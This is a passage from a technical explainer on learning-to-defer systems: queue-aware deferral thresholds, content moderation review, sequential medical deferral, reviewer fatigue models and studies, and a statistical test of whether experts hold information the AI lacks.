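| 1 | 0.391 | 60.9% |
| 2 | 0.477 | 52.3% |
| 4 | 0.649 | 35.1% |
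| 7 | 0.906 | 9.4% |
| 8 | queue full | never |

If there were no penalty for waiting, the threshold would be 75%. Each waiting case lowers it by 8.6 points, so an answer with a 50% chance of being right goes to an expert when two cases are waiting but not when four are.

In earlier rounds, a deferral also delays later cases. Suppose one more round remains, the queue is empty, and an answer with a 50% chance of being right is certain to arrive next. The system will defer that answer. If the present case is also deferred, it will still be in the queue by then with probability 0.65, in which case it will delay the next one by 2.9 rounds on average, at a cost of 0.086. This possible delay adds 0.056 to the marginal cost and lowers the threshold from 69.4% to 63.9%. The paper proves that 69.4% is the highest threshold the best policy uses with these cost settings.

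The model assumes that the experts are always right. If they were wrong on 10% of cases of every kind, each threshold in the table would fall by ten points, to 59.4% with an empty queue and 25.1% with four cases waiting. The model also assumes that average review time is the same at every level of AI confidence, though the paper acknowledges that low-confidence cases may be harder to review. It leaves out expert fatigue, which *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* includes. Applying the rule requires the value of $p$ at each confidence level, which a companion algorithm learns from completed reviews.

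### Deciding who is served first

In that model, the deferral policy does not control which waiting case the experts take next. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) let the system decide both which cases to defer and which waiting case to review next. They cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the second quarter of 2023, or about four million posts a month per reviewer.

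When a post arrives, the AI sees its type, for instance a text with certain words in it, and immediately keeps or removes it. This decision stands until a reviewer changes it, so the cost of waiting is whatever harm a wrong decision does in the meantime. Let $r$ be the expected harm per period under the AI's better option, and let $\ell$ be the post's lifetime, the number of periods in which people view it. An unreviewed post does expected harm of $r\ell$. The system sends a post to review if

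$$\beta\, r\,\ell\;\geq\;Q,$$

where $Q$ is the number of posts of the same type already waiting and $\beta$ is a constant equal to one over the square root of the number of types times the longest lifetime.

Suppose there are two types of post, text and video, both with a lifetime of 200 periods, so $\beta=0.05$. Each period that a post stays up, it does one unit of harm if it is harmful and one unit of good if it is harmless. Half of the text posts are harmful, so keeping or removing one has an expected loss of 0.5. Of the videos, 95% are harmful, so removing one has an expected loss of 0.05. The system admits a text post for review when at most five text posts are waiting, and a video only when no videos are waiting.

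When reviewers are free, they take the oldest post of the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed. If they check texts twice as fast as videos, they take a text next when one of each is waiting, but a video when three videos and one text are waiting.

Lykouris and Weng use an example to show why fixed rules fail. One post arrives per period, all posts are of the same type, and the reviewer finishes one review every two periods on average. Their benchmark is an idealised policy that reviews half of the posts without delay. If the AI decides everything, the loss is twice the benchmark. If every post goes to review, the backlog grows by one post every two periods, and the reviewer eventually reaches posts only after people have stopped viewing them. The loss is then at least a third above the benchmark. A fixed threshold on the AI's estimate does no better, because all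 the posts fall on the same side of it.

Under these two policies, the average excess over the benchmark can grow in proportion to the lifetime of the posts. Under the queue-length rule, it grows only with the square root of that lifetime, and Lykouris and Weng prove that no deterministic stationary policy can avoid growth of that order. Their rule also doesn't need forecasts of how many posts will arrive or how many reviewers will be on duty, whereas the threshold rule in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* needs arrival and service rates. But Lykouris and Weng's benchmark is an approximation, whereas *To Defer or Not to Defer?* compares its algorithm with the best policy for the same queue. Both models assume perfect reviewers.

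Serving the type with the largest product can leave unusual posts unreviewed. Before the AI has a reliable estimate of how harmful videos are, the text queue can stay so long that reviewers never reach a video, and the AI never learns that most videos are harmful. Lykouris and Weng prevent this with a one-place priority queue, reserved for a post whose label would most help the AI.

### When a late answer is worth nothing

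A post's lifetime is a gradual deadline, because each period of delay slightly reduces the value of reviewing the post. Other deadlines are abrupt. For example, an analyst's verdict on a payment may be useless once the bank has released the money.

An abrupt deadline changes the threshold rule considerably. Say a new case in the queue above, where the service rate is 0.35 and the review cost is 0.25, needs an answer within six rounds. If the expert is late, the AI's answer stands and the review cost still applies. If we ignore the waiting charge and the effect on later cases for simplicity, the expert's help is worth $(1-p)$ multiplied by the chance that it comes in time.

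| Cases waiting | Chance that the review is in time | Defer if the AI's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 73% |
| 1 | 68% | 63% |
| 2 | 35% | 29% |
| 3 | 12% | never |

When three cases are waiting, even an answer certain to be wrong isn't worth sending to an expert. If the system applied only the waiting penalty, it would still defer answers less than 44% likely to be right. Expired cases should also leave the queue, because every minute spent on one delays the others.

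### Deferring before the harm is done

Human help can also come too late because of what the AI has already done. In *Pre-emptive learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021) consider an AI that treats a patient over many steps and can hand any step to a clinician. A treatment may look harmless today and lead to a crisis a week later. A policy based only on each step's immediate result will not defer until the crisis arrives.

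Their method, Sequential Learning-to-Defer, compares deferring now with deferring one step later. A revised version from December 2022, *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, states the rule as

$$P\big(V_{\text{AI now}}<V_{\text{clinician now}}-c\big)>\tau.$$

Each $V$ is the expected total outcome for the patient, including the effects of any later deferrals. The cost of calling the clinician is $c$, and $\tau$ is a safety threshold. The revised paper recommends that medical experts choose $c$, with a lower value in critical care than in chronic care.

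To estimate the probability, the method uses past records to model how patients change under each treatment. The records leave some doubt about this, so it draws many plausible versions of the model. Working backwards from the last step, it computes both outcomes for every patient state under each version. The estimated probability for each state is the share of versions in which treatment by the AI is worse by more than $c$. The model allows patients' responses to treatment to change over time, as they do when a disease progresses.

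The 2021 paper tested the method on three simulators, where higher scores are better. The first was a small artificial problem with eight states, in which the AI made bad choices in states 2 to 4 but the penalty came only in state 6. The second modelled diabetic patients with sepsis, and the AI chose treatments at random from a certain step onward. The third modelled ten adolescents with type 1 diabetes over 24 hours, and the AI acted at random for several hours of the day.

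| | Artificial problem | Sepsis | Type 1 diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 4.88 | −0.83 | 25.8 |
| Deferral based on the immediate result | 4.87 | −0.39 | 64.9 |
| Full method | 5.85 | −0.34 | 65.2 |
| Full method, assuming responses never change | 5.94 | −1.46 | 50.4 |

Looking ahead helped most in the artificial problem, where deferral based on immediate results gained nothing over the AI alone. In the diabetes simulator, looking ahead made almost no difference, because the AI's bad treatments did harm at once and a policy that considered only immediate results could detect it. Modelling change over time mattered in both medical simulators, but in the artificial problem the simpler model did slightly better. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the simpler model having more samples for each estimate.

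These results show that the method can find a fault the researchers planted. The simulated clinician was a noisy copy of a treatment policy learned from the simulator's own data. The method also assumes that all past records come from a single way of treating patients. Joshi and colleagues call this assumption untestable, and it is doubtful for any hospital with more than one doctor.

In their model, too, the clinician takes over the moment the AI defers. If she needs three steps to arrive, the AI has to treat the patient in the meantime, so it must call her three steps earlier, with less evidence that the patient will need her. Calling early also brings in patients who would have recovered anyway, which lengthens the queue for everyone else. Joshi and colleagues test only a constant cost $c$. A natural design would replace it with the marginal cost of joining the queue, so that on a busy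 ward the AI calls early only for patients who can't safely wait.

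## Allowing for hurry and fatigue

So far each reviewer has had a fixed error rate $e_H(x)$ for each kind of case. In practice, her error rate also depends on the length of the review in minutes, $t$, and the number of cases she has decided since her last rest, $n$, so we can write it as $e_H(x,t,n)$. Each deferral therefore changes the value of the next, because it leaves less time for other cases and may make her less accurate for the rest of the day.

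### How long a review should take

In the benefits office, a type B review takes 5 minutes and lowers the error rate from the AI's 20% to 10%, which saves 10, or 2.00 a minute. If the office cuts the review to 3 minutes and the human error rate rises to $e$, the saving per minute becomes $100(0.20-e)/3$. The shorter review saves more per minute only if $e$ is below 14%.

This test allows slightly too many errors, because the freed minutes go to type C claims, which save only 1.75 a minute. Two minutes there save 3.50, which offsets 3.5 extra errors per 100 type B claims, so the real limit is 13.5%. At an error rate of 14%, the office would save 1,200 on type B claims and 1,050 on 50 type C claims. The total of 2,250 is 86 less than the greedy plan saved with five-minute reviews.

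More generally, the office should choose the $t$ that maximises $c\,[e_A(x)-e_H(x,t)]-\lambda t$, where $\lambda$ is the shadow price of a minute. A reviewer should keep reading as long as the next minute lowers her chance of error by more than $\lambda/c$, which is 1.75 percentage points here. The table uses invented error rates and gives type C all the minutes left over from type B.

| Minutes per type B review | Human error rate | Saving per claim, before time | Saving after charging 1.75 a minute | Total saving a day |
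|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 3 | −0.50 | 1,986 |
| 3 | 12% | 8 | 2.75 | 2,650 |
| 4 | 10.5% | 9.5 | 2.50 | 2,593 |
| 5 | 10% | 10 | 1.25 | 2,336 |

Three minutes is best, because a fourth would remove only 1.5 points of error. On a quiet day, when spare minutes have no other use, five is better. At two minutes, the review isn't worth the time, so the AI should keep the claim.

An office can't estimate these error rates from its ordinary records. Reviewers spend longer on difficult claims, so the longest reviews may well contain the most errors. To find out how an extra minute affects errors, the office would have to assign time limits at random and compare the results.

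### How one review affects the next

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every review adds 0.1 percentage points to a caseworker's chance of error on each later claim that day. She already has 40 claims to review, and the system is considering giving her a 41st. If she reviews it first, her chance of error rises by 0.1 points on each of the other 40. If she reviews it last, her chance of error on the extra claim is 4 points higher. Wherever the extra claim falls in the order, the additional expected error from fatigue totals 4 points, which costs 4 when an error costs 100.

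If a rested caseworker would save 3 by reviewing a claim, the AI should therefore still decide that claim at any time of day. A policy based only on her current fatigue would defer it to her first thing in the morning. The effect on later cases resembles the delay that someone joining a queue causes for those behind, except that later cases get worse decisions instead of longer waits.

Fatigue can also change which claims are best to defer. Suppose tiredness adds $g$ percentage points to the human error rate on every type of claim. Deferring a type B claim then reduces the error rate by $(10-g)/5$ points per minute of review, and deferring a type C claim reduces it by $(21-g)/12$. Type B gives the larger reduction per minute until $g$ reaches about 2.1. Above that, type C does, because the same loss of accuracy is spread over 12 minutes instead of 5. On this assumption, caseworkers should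 do the short reviews while they are fresh. The advice could reverse if tiredness reduces accuracy more on long medical files.

### What measurements of readers show

The belief that people miss more the longer they search dates from the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) points out that regulators have based rules on it, including breaks every 20 to 30 minutes for airport baggage screeners, but that most of the evidence comes from laboratories.

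Mou and colleagues cite an 11-point fall in specificity among mammogram readers, which comes from *Impact of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2020). The radiologists read test sets in workshops, and a third of the cases were cancers, far more than in screening. After the late-morning low, specificity recovered almost to its early-morning level between 2 and 4 pm (81.39%), then fell to 73.95% between 4 and 6 pm. Time of day did not significantly affect cancer detection or a score that measures detection across all levels of suspicion.

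These figures probably come from different radiologists at different times of the morning. A conference version, *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (2020), reports 197 assessments, apparently one for each of the 197 radiologists. In *Time of day does not affect radiologists' accuracy in Breast lesion Detection*, 69 experienced radiologists read 50 cases at assigned hours between 7 a.m. and 8 p.m., and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly between hours.

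Two much larger studies used records of routine screening. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed the mammograms of about 1.07 million women in England, read by 360 specialists. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway. Both estimated how a reader's performance changed with the number of women's mammograms examined since the last break. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers the reader detected.

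| | Early in a session | Late in a session |
|---|---|---|
| England: women recalled for further tests | 4.66% (start) | 3.24% (200th woman) |
| England: mean reading time | 73.7 seconds | 55.1 seconds |
| Norway: sensitivity | 88.6% (10th woman) | 85.9% (150th woman) |
| Norway: specificity | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Norway: median reading time | 35 seconds | 23 seconds |

In England, as readers worked through 200 women's cases, cancer detection did not change significantly and false alarms fell. The order of the women doesn't explain this. In half of the underlying trial, the second reader took the list in the opposite order to the first, and both recalled fewer women as they went on. After a break of 20 minutes or more, the recall rate rose partway back to its level at the start of the day.

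The English and Norwegian results are closer than they look. The English study estimated that the odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five additional women, with a confidence interval from a 0.6% fall to a 0.08% rise. Compounded from the 10th woman to the 150th, this interval includes the Norwegian fall in detected cancers from 4.0 to 3.7 per 1,000 readings. In the Norwegian sensitivity figures, a cancer counts as missed only if the other radiologist detected it.

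Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that as a session goes on, readers' ability stays the same but they become less willing to call a mammogram suspicious. Since nearly all the women are healthy, this raises overall accuracy, so a deferral policy based only on accuracy would favour a reader late in a session. With about five cancers per 1,000 women, the Norwegian changes in sensitivity and specificity amount to roughly 80 fewer false alarms for each additional missed cancer. A policy that weighs the two kinds of error should favour the late reader only if it treats a missed cancer as less serious than about 80 false alarms. A hospital should therefore record how both kinds of error change during a session.

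From the Norwegian data, Backmann and colleagues estimated that shorter reading times accounted for 17% of the decline in the odds of a correct positive reading. The radiologists chose their own reading times, so a manager can't use this estimate to predict what would happen if she imposed the same speed.

The pattern differs in other tasks. The review *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) describes a study of ten trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours. In the last two hours, 2% of their reports needed major correction, compared with 1% earlier. *The "Hungry Judge" Effect on Prostate MRI Reporting* (Becker, Woo and colleagues, 2024) examined 35,004 reports and found that radiologists gave malignant scores slightly more often later in the day. The average score rose by only 0.005 an hour, but this shift was in the opposite direction from the one in mammography.

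The effect of fatigue also depends on experience. In *Variations in breast cancer detection rates during mammogram-reading sessions* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2021), ten radiologists read 60 cases without a break. According to the thesis that includes this work, *Factors Causing Variability When Reading Mammograms*, experienced readers found more cancers towards the end and less experienced readers found fewer. A single fatigue curve for the whole staff would therefore be wrong for both groups.

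Hurry may be what makes long sessions harmful. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study of 22 airport baggage screeners whose performance clearly declined over time only when bags arrived at a high rate. The English mammogram readers set their own pace and chose their own breaks, which may be why they didn't miss more cancers during long sessions. Reviewers lose that control when a deferral system sends them cases at a fixed rate, so the English result may not apply to them.

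### Planning for fatigue in advance

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* introduces a method called FALCON, which assumes a fatigue curve and plans the whole session around it. Let $\rho$ be the number of cases the human has decided so far and $L$ the number of cases in the session. Her accuracy is

$$w(\rho)=\begin{cases}w_0+(w_{\text{peak}}-w_0)\left(\dfrac{\rho}{\hat\rho L}\right)^2 & \text{if }\rho\leq\hat\rho L,\\[2ex] w_{\text{base}}+\dfrac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{k(\rho-\bar\rho L)}} & \text{if }\rho>\hat\rho L.\end{cases}$$

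The upper line is a warm-up from $w_0$ to $w_{\text{peak}}$. The lower line is an S-shaped decline towards $w_{\text{base}}$. The decline is half complete after $\bar\rho L$ cases and is steeper for larger $k$. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after 5 reviews, and falls to 85% after 38 and 73% after 60.

The policy sees the image and the human's workload $\rho$. If it defers, $\rho$ rises by one; otherwise $\rho$ stays where it is. To see what the best policy would do, let $p$ be the AI's chance of being right on case $t$, and let $V_{t+1}(\rho)$ be the expected number of correct decisions in the rest of the session. Leaving workload limits aside, the policy should defer when

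$$w(\rho)-p\;>\;V_{t+1}(\rho)-V_{t+1}(\rho+1).$$

The left side is the immediate gain in accuracy. The right side is the number of later correct decisions that would be lost by adding one more review now. The right side can be negative during the warm-up, because practice improves the human's later decisions. It may then be worth giving her a case the AI would handle slightly better.

FALCON doesn't calculate $V$ exactly. It trains a neural network by trial and error in a simulator:

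1. The simulator draws a random sequence of images and a random fatigue curve from a preset range.
2. The network decides each case in turn whether to defer. It combines features of the image with the workload and keeps a memory of earlier steps.
3. The training algorithm makes choices more likely if they led to more correct decisions than expected, after subtracting a penalty for breaking the workload limits.
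4. If the average number of deferrals is above the upper limit, the penalty on deferring rises. If it is below the lower limit, the penalty on keeping cases rises.

To get coverage of about 40%, the researchers required the network to defer 55% to 65% of cases. The lower limit lets them compare methods at the same coverage. An office would need a lower limit only if it had another reason to keep its reviewers busy.

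The researchers also built a benchmark, FA-L2D, from four image datasets: everyday objects, colon tissue, mouse bone, and photographs labelled with emotions. They scored each method by its accuracy averaged over all coverage levels. FALCON beat the best competing method by 3.0 points on the everyday objects and by 0.9 to 1.5 points on the other three. When the researchers trained every method on the fatigue pattern used to test it, FALCON's lead on the everyday objects was 0.8 points with a nearly constant expert, 3.8 with ordinary fatigue, and 5.0 with an expert whose accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases.

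The rival methods assume that human performance stays constant, and all of the fatigue in these scores is also an assumption. In the main tests, the curves fall towards a floor 20 to 70 points below the peak, a far larger drop than in any of the clinical records above. FALCON also came first in a further test that used a measured curve from 1997, in which radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. But the researchers applied that curve to simulated answers about colon tissue.

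The simulated human is also as likely to err on an easy image as on a hard one. Every case adds the same amount of fatigue, and she never recovers during a session. Training therefore doesn't reward a policy for scheduling breaks or saving her for the cases that suit her best. In the benefits office, such a policy would treat a five-minute claim and a twelve-minute claim as equally tiring. The researchers acknowledge that fatigue varies between people and that difficult cases are more tiring than easy ones.

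### Following an expert's recent results

Expert drift is a change in a human's accuracy over time, whether from fatigue, practice, or loss of interest. Mou and colleagues present a method for handling it, Expert-Drift-Adapted Learning to Defer (EDA-L2D), which doesn't assume that accuracy follows a curve of any particular shape. The optimal accuracy rule stays the same except that it uses the human's accuracy at her current position in the session.

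The simpler version of EDA-L2D has a separate "defer" output for each position in the session, so it can learn, for example, that the 40th case is usually a bad one to defer. The other version uses a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from one case to the next. It processes each case as follows:

1. The network extracts features from the image.
2. It updates its summary with these features and with whether the expert's last checked answer was right.
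3. It scores every label and the option to defer, and the highest score decides.
4. If the expert answers and someone checks the answer, the network receives the result at the next case. Otherwise it keeps the last known result.

Mou and colleagues train with the surrogate loss from Mozannar and Sontag, summed over the session, and prove that minimizing it gives the optimal rule for each position.

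The main test used accuracy curves from three real people, who had each labelled 200 CIFAR-10 photographs. The researchers compressed each curve to 50 steps. At each step, a simulated expert answered with the accuracy given by the curve. The table shows the accuracy of the whole system in percent.

| | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning to defer | 90.4 | 91.5 | 93.9 |
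| Separate "defer" output per position | 93.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| Recurrent network | 93.7 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| Recurrent network without feedback | 93.3 | 93.6 | 94.8 |

The gains over ordinary learning to defer range from 0.9 to 3.5 points. Mou and colleagues then replayed the annotators' actual answers, which also reflect how hard each person found particular images. In this test, the recurrent network gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, and only the 0.8-point gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

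The drift in this test is measured but unusual. Of 2,571 annotators, only 18 lost more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their session, and half of those failed the dataset's attention checks. Annotator 454, who gave the largest gain, was one of them. This annotator was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got sharply worse, perhaps from boredom as much as fatigue.

Another weakness of the replay is that it used the same 200 answers from which the researchers had estimated each curve, so the curves already showed when each person's accuracy would fall. Annotator 1004 dropped to about 15% accuracy around images 100 to 120 and then recovered. A lapse like that is unlikely to come at the same point in the next session. Checking whether the method works on a new day would require training it on some of a person's sessions and testing it on others.

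This also explains why withholding feedback lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. The position in the session already gave the network most of the information it needed. When the simulated expert unexpectedly lost a further 15 points for five images, feedback improved performance by up to 0.58 points. Even with feedback, the recurrent network's lead over ordinary learning to defer shrank during the lapse, from 2.2 points to 0.7 for annotator 1004.

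In many offices, feedback will come too late to help. A caseworker may not learn that a refusal was wrong until after an appeal, and the English screening study followed women for three years to find the cancers that readers had missed. In the test with annotator 454, delivering the results every ten images instead of immediately reduced the benefit of feedback from 0.36 to 0.15 points. The version with one "defer" output per position needs no feedback once trained. It also avoids keeping a running record of each reviewer's mistakes, which a manager could use to monitor staff.

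### How much fatigue it takes to matter

Mou and colleagues' test on chest X-rays is the most informative about allowing for hurry and fatigue, though not for its headline result. They used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 X-rays from Stanford Hospital, and measured AUROC, the chance that the system scores a random X-ray with a given finding above a random one without it. EDA-L2D raised the average AUROC over 14 findings from 0.792 to 0.837, or to 0.836 with the recurrent version. With a fatigue pattern from an emergency department, the average rose from 0.774 to about 0.807.

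The pattern came from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, which measured how closely each preliminary report matched the final one. Similarity declined during the day, partly recovered around midday, and recovered less towards the end of the week. Because similarity is not accuracy, Mou and colleagues rescaled the pattern to run from 69.5% to 88.5%. These were the lowest and highest results of three radiologists across five conditions, so the size of the fatigue effect in the rescaled curve came from differences between people and diseases.

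This swing of 19 points was too small to change the deferral decisions, so the researchers doubled the differences in accuracy between days and multiplied the differences within a day by six, or by three for the emergency department. The simulated radiologist's accuracy then ranged from a low of 50% or 53% to a high of 100%. The researchers call this a stress test and don't claim that it estimates real performance. For a hospital considering the method, the more useful finding is that the smaller swing didn't change the decisions.

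Under a rule that sends each case to whoever is more accurate, a change in the human's accuracy matters only if it changes which of the two that is. If the radiologist is 92% accurate in the morning and 86% in the afternoon, she should read films on which the AI is 80% accurate all day. Films on which the AI is 90% accurate should go to her only in the morning. Ordinary learning to defer, trained on her daily average of 89%, would leave those films with the AI all day and lose two percentage points of accuracy on them each morning.

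When time is scarce, a smaller drop in people's accuracy can change which cases they should review. In the benefits office, losing 2.1 points of accuracy to fatigue was enough to put type C ahead of type B for review, although the caseworkers were still far more accurate than the AI on both. These studies don't detect such a change because they compare only accuracy at a given coverage, which treats every review as taking the same time.

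Before building a deferral system, an office can measure how its reviewers' errors change over a shift. It can give two groups of reviewers the same claims in opposite orders, as the English trial did, and compare the errors on each claim when it comes early and when it comes late. If the difference is large enough to change a decision, the office could start by using a separate error rate for each hour of the shift. It should also repeat the test after breaks and keep sending an occasional case to reviewers the system classifies as tired. Mou and colleagues warn that a system that has almost stopped deferring to someone cannot detect when she has recovered.

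## Testing whether the human knows something the AI does not

In the benefits office, caseworkers beat the AI on type C claims because they can open a medical file that the AI can't. The office knew about the file before it designed its policy. In many workplaces, nobody knows whether the human has useful private information, meaning facts about a case that she has or can look up and the AI lacks. A doctor may believe that she notices things that the chart leaves out. She may be right, or her extra impressions may only make her decisions less consistent. The answer determines whether a better model trained on the same records could eventually match her on every case, because no such model can fully capture useful information that the records lack.

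### Why the AI lacks the information

Some facts never enter a record. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. If a patient has rarely seen a doctor, her record may not show that she takes them, and the emergency physician finds out by asking her.

Other facts are recorded in a form the AI can't use, such as free-text notes or scanned letters. Software can now convert some of these records. For example, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) used a program called CheXbert to turn radiologists' written reports into labels.

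Law and privacy rules bar the AI from other facts, like the claimants' medical files. The rules can also limit the AI's information indirectly. Agarwal and colleagues point out that, to comply with the privacy law HIPAA, someone has to review American patients' notes by hand before the notes can go into a dataset. Large collections of notes are therefore much harder to build than large collections of images.

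How long the human's advantage lasts depends on why the AI lacks the information. If a hospital starts asking every patient about blood thinners and recording the answers, or converts its old notes into a form the AI can read, the AI can use those facts too. If the law bars the AI from using the information, the advantage lasts until the law changes. Statistical tests for private information don't show which of these situations applies, so whoever runs one also has to ask the experts what they look at.

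### Why comparing accuracy doesn't settle it

Suppose the outcome $Y$ is the sum of two numbers, $X$ and $U$, plus some random noise. The AI sees only $X$. The expert sees both but uses them clumsily, because she notices only whether each number is positive or negative. In the example given by Alur and colleagues, her prediction is

$$\hat Y=\text{sign}(X)+\text{sign}(U)+\text{noise},$$

where the sign is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one.

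In a numerical example without noise, $X$ is −6, −2, 2 or 6 and $U$ is −1 or 1, all equally likely. The AI's best prediction is $X$, which is always off by 1. When $X=6$ and $U=1$, the outcome is 7 but the expert predicts 2. Over all the combinations, she is off by 3 on average, three times as much as the AI.

Yet her predictions contain information about $U$, which the AI can't know. When $X=6$, she predicts 2 if $U$ is 1 and 0 if $U$ is −1. Anyone who has both $X$ and her prediction can work out $U$ and predict every outcome exactly.

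Another expert might ignore $U$ and always predict the sign of $X$. He would also miss by 3 on average, making him as accurate as the first expert by this measure, but his predictions would add no information beyond $X$. Beating the AI wouldn't prove much either, because the AI might make poor use of $X$.

### The swapping test

Alur and colleagues therefore test a different hypothesis. If the expert has no useful private information, then among cases with the same $X$ her predictions are unrelated to the outcomes. In symbols, the hypothesis is

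$$H_0:\;Y\perp \hat Y\mid X,$$

where $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of". Rejecting $H_0$ is evidence that she adds something that no algorithm could extract from $X$. The test, called ExpertTest, has five steps:

1. Choose a number of pairs, $L$, and a measure of distance between cases. Pair the two cases that look most alike to the algorithm, then the next two, until there are $L$ pairs.
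2. Add up the expert's loss on these cases, for example her squared errors.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two predictions and leave the outcomes where they are. This produces one shuffled record.
4. Repeat the shuffling $K$ times, and let $\tau$ be the share of shuffled records with a lower loss than the real one. Break ties at random.
5. Reject $H_0$ if $\tau$ is small. The p-value is $\tau+1/(K+1)$, which is practically $\tau$ when $K$ is large.

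Suppose two cases both have $X=6$, with outcomes of 7 and 5. The expert who uses $U$ predicted 2 and 0, so her squared errors add up to 25 + 25 = 50. Swapping her two predictions raises the total to 49 + 9 = 58, because she had used $U$ to give the higher prediction to the case with the higher outcome. The expert who ignores $U$ predicted 1 both times, so swapping his predictions changes nothing.

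If the test used absolute error as its loss, her total would be 10 before and after the swap, and the test would not detect her knowledge of $U$. Alur and colleagues note that the p-value is valid for any loss, but that the test's power to detect private information depends heavily on the choice of loss.

The p-value is valid because, under $H_0$, two predictions for cases with the same $X$ were equally likely to come in the opposite order. The real record is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the shuffled ones. With 1,000 shuffles, the chance that no more than 50 of them score better than the real record is about 5%.

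This argument needs pairs with identical $X$, and most datasets contain few. When the cases in a pair are merely close, the two orders are no longer exactly equally likely. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest gap, over all pairs, between one half and the probability of the order that actually occurred. Alur and colleagues prove that if $H_0$ is true, then

$$P(\tau\leq\alpha)\;\leq\;\alpha+\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^L\big)+\frac{1}{K+1}.$$

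With $\alpha$ at 5%, 1,000 shuffles and $\varepsilon$ at 0.001, the bound on the false-alarm rate is about 15% for 100 pairs and 68% for 1,000 pairs. Using more pairs gives the test more power, but it also raises this bound and requires matching cases that are further apart.

The extra error vanishes in large samples if the number of pairs is suitable and the expert's predictions change smoothly with $X$. A caseworker who applies a sharp cut-off breaks the smoothness condition. Suppose she refuses everyone with savings above 10,000, as the rules require. Claimants with 9,990 and 10,010 look almost identical, but she correctly decides their claims differently. The test could then wrongly indicate that she has private information, even though she used only what was on the form.

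Images are harder to test, because no two X-rays are close pixel by pixel. One option is to let $X$ be the AI's prediction and pair cases with the same score. A rejection then shows only that the human adds something to this particular AI, perhaps a detail in the image that the AI doesn't use, and retraining the AI could remove the human's advantage. Another option is to train two models to predict the outcome, one with the human's prediction as an input and one without, and compare them on new cases. Alur and colleagues regard this as a complement to their test, since most learning algorithms don't produce a p-value as easy to interpret as the one from their test.

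### Emergency doctors and a bleeding score

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, who came to three American emergency departments between 2014 and 2018. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk that runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine facts about the patient, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. Guidelines suggest that patients with a score of 0 or 1 can safely go home.

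The researchers treated admission as a prediction of an adverse outcome. They counted an outcome as adverse if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home at first and returned to hospital within 30 days. About 42% of the patients had such an outcome.

| | Admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
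| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors were less accurate than all three of these simple rules, although they missed the fewest patients who needed care. A comparison of accuracy would favour automation, but the swapping test, with 1,000 shuffles, led to a different conclusion. The patients in each pair were identical on all nine facts, except in 265 of the 1,808 pairs in the last row.

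| Pairs | Pairs where a swap changes the number of errors | Of these, pairs where the doctors admitted the right patient | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 13 | 12 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 23 | 21 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 42 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 70 | 66 | below 0.001 |

A swap changes the number of errors only if the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had an adverse outcome. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical scores and inputs, this happened 44 times. In 42 of the 44 pairs, the doctors admitted the patient who had the adverse outcome. Under $H_0$ they were equally likely to have admitted either patient in each of these pairs, and the chance of 42 or more correct admissions out of 44 is less than one in a billion. The result doesn't depend on how the two kinds of error are weighted, since each of these swaps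 adds or removes both a missed patient and a needless admission.

The rejection implies that no algorithm restricted to the nine facts could capture all the information the doctors used, but an algorithm with the full electronic record might.

A small p-value also doesn't show how much the doctors' information helps them. The counts give a rough estimate for the 2,000 patients in the 1,000 identical pairs. The doctors made 4 errors in the 44 pairs that matter. If they had tossed a coin to decide which patient in each pair to admit, they would have made 44 on average. Their information therefore prevented about 40 errors, or 2 per 100 patients, which is much less than the 11-point difference in accuracy between the doctors and the rule of admitting patients with a score above 2.

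The test also does not identify the cases in which the information helps. It produces one result for the whole set of pairs, and patients with unusual readings are less likely to have an exact match. A deferral policy requires an estimate for each kind of case, because the doctors might know much more than the AI about patients with middling scores but nothing extra about the rest.

A failure to reject the null hypothesis would be weak evidence for automation, because the test detects private information only if it changed a recorded decision. If a doctor could recognise the most urgent patients but admitted everyone, the test would not detect that knowledge.

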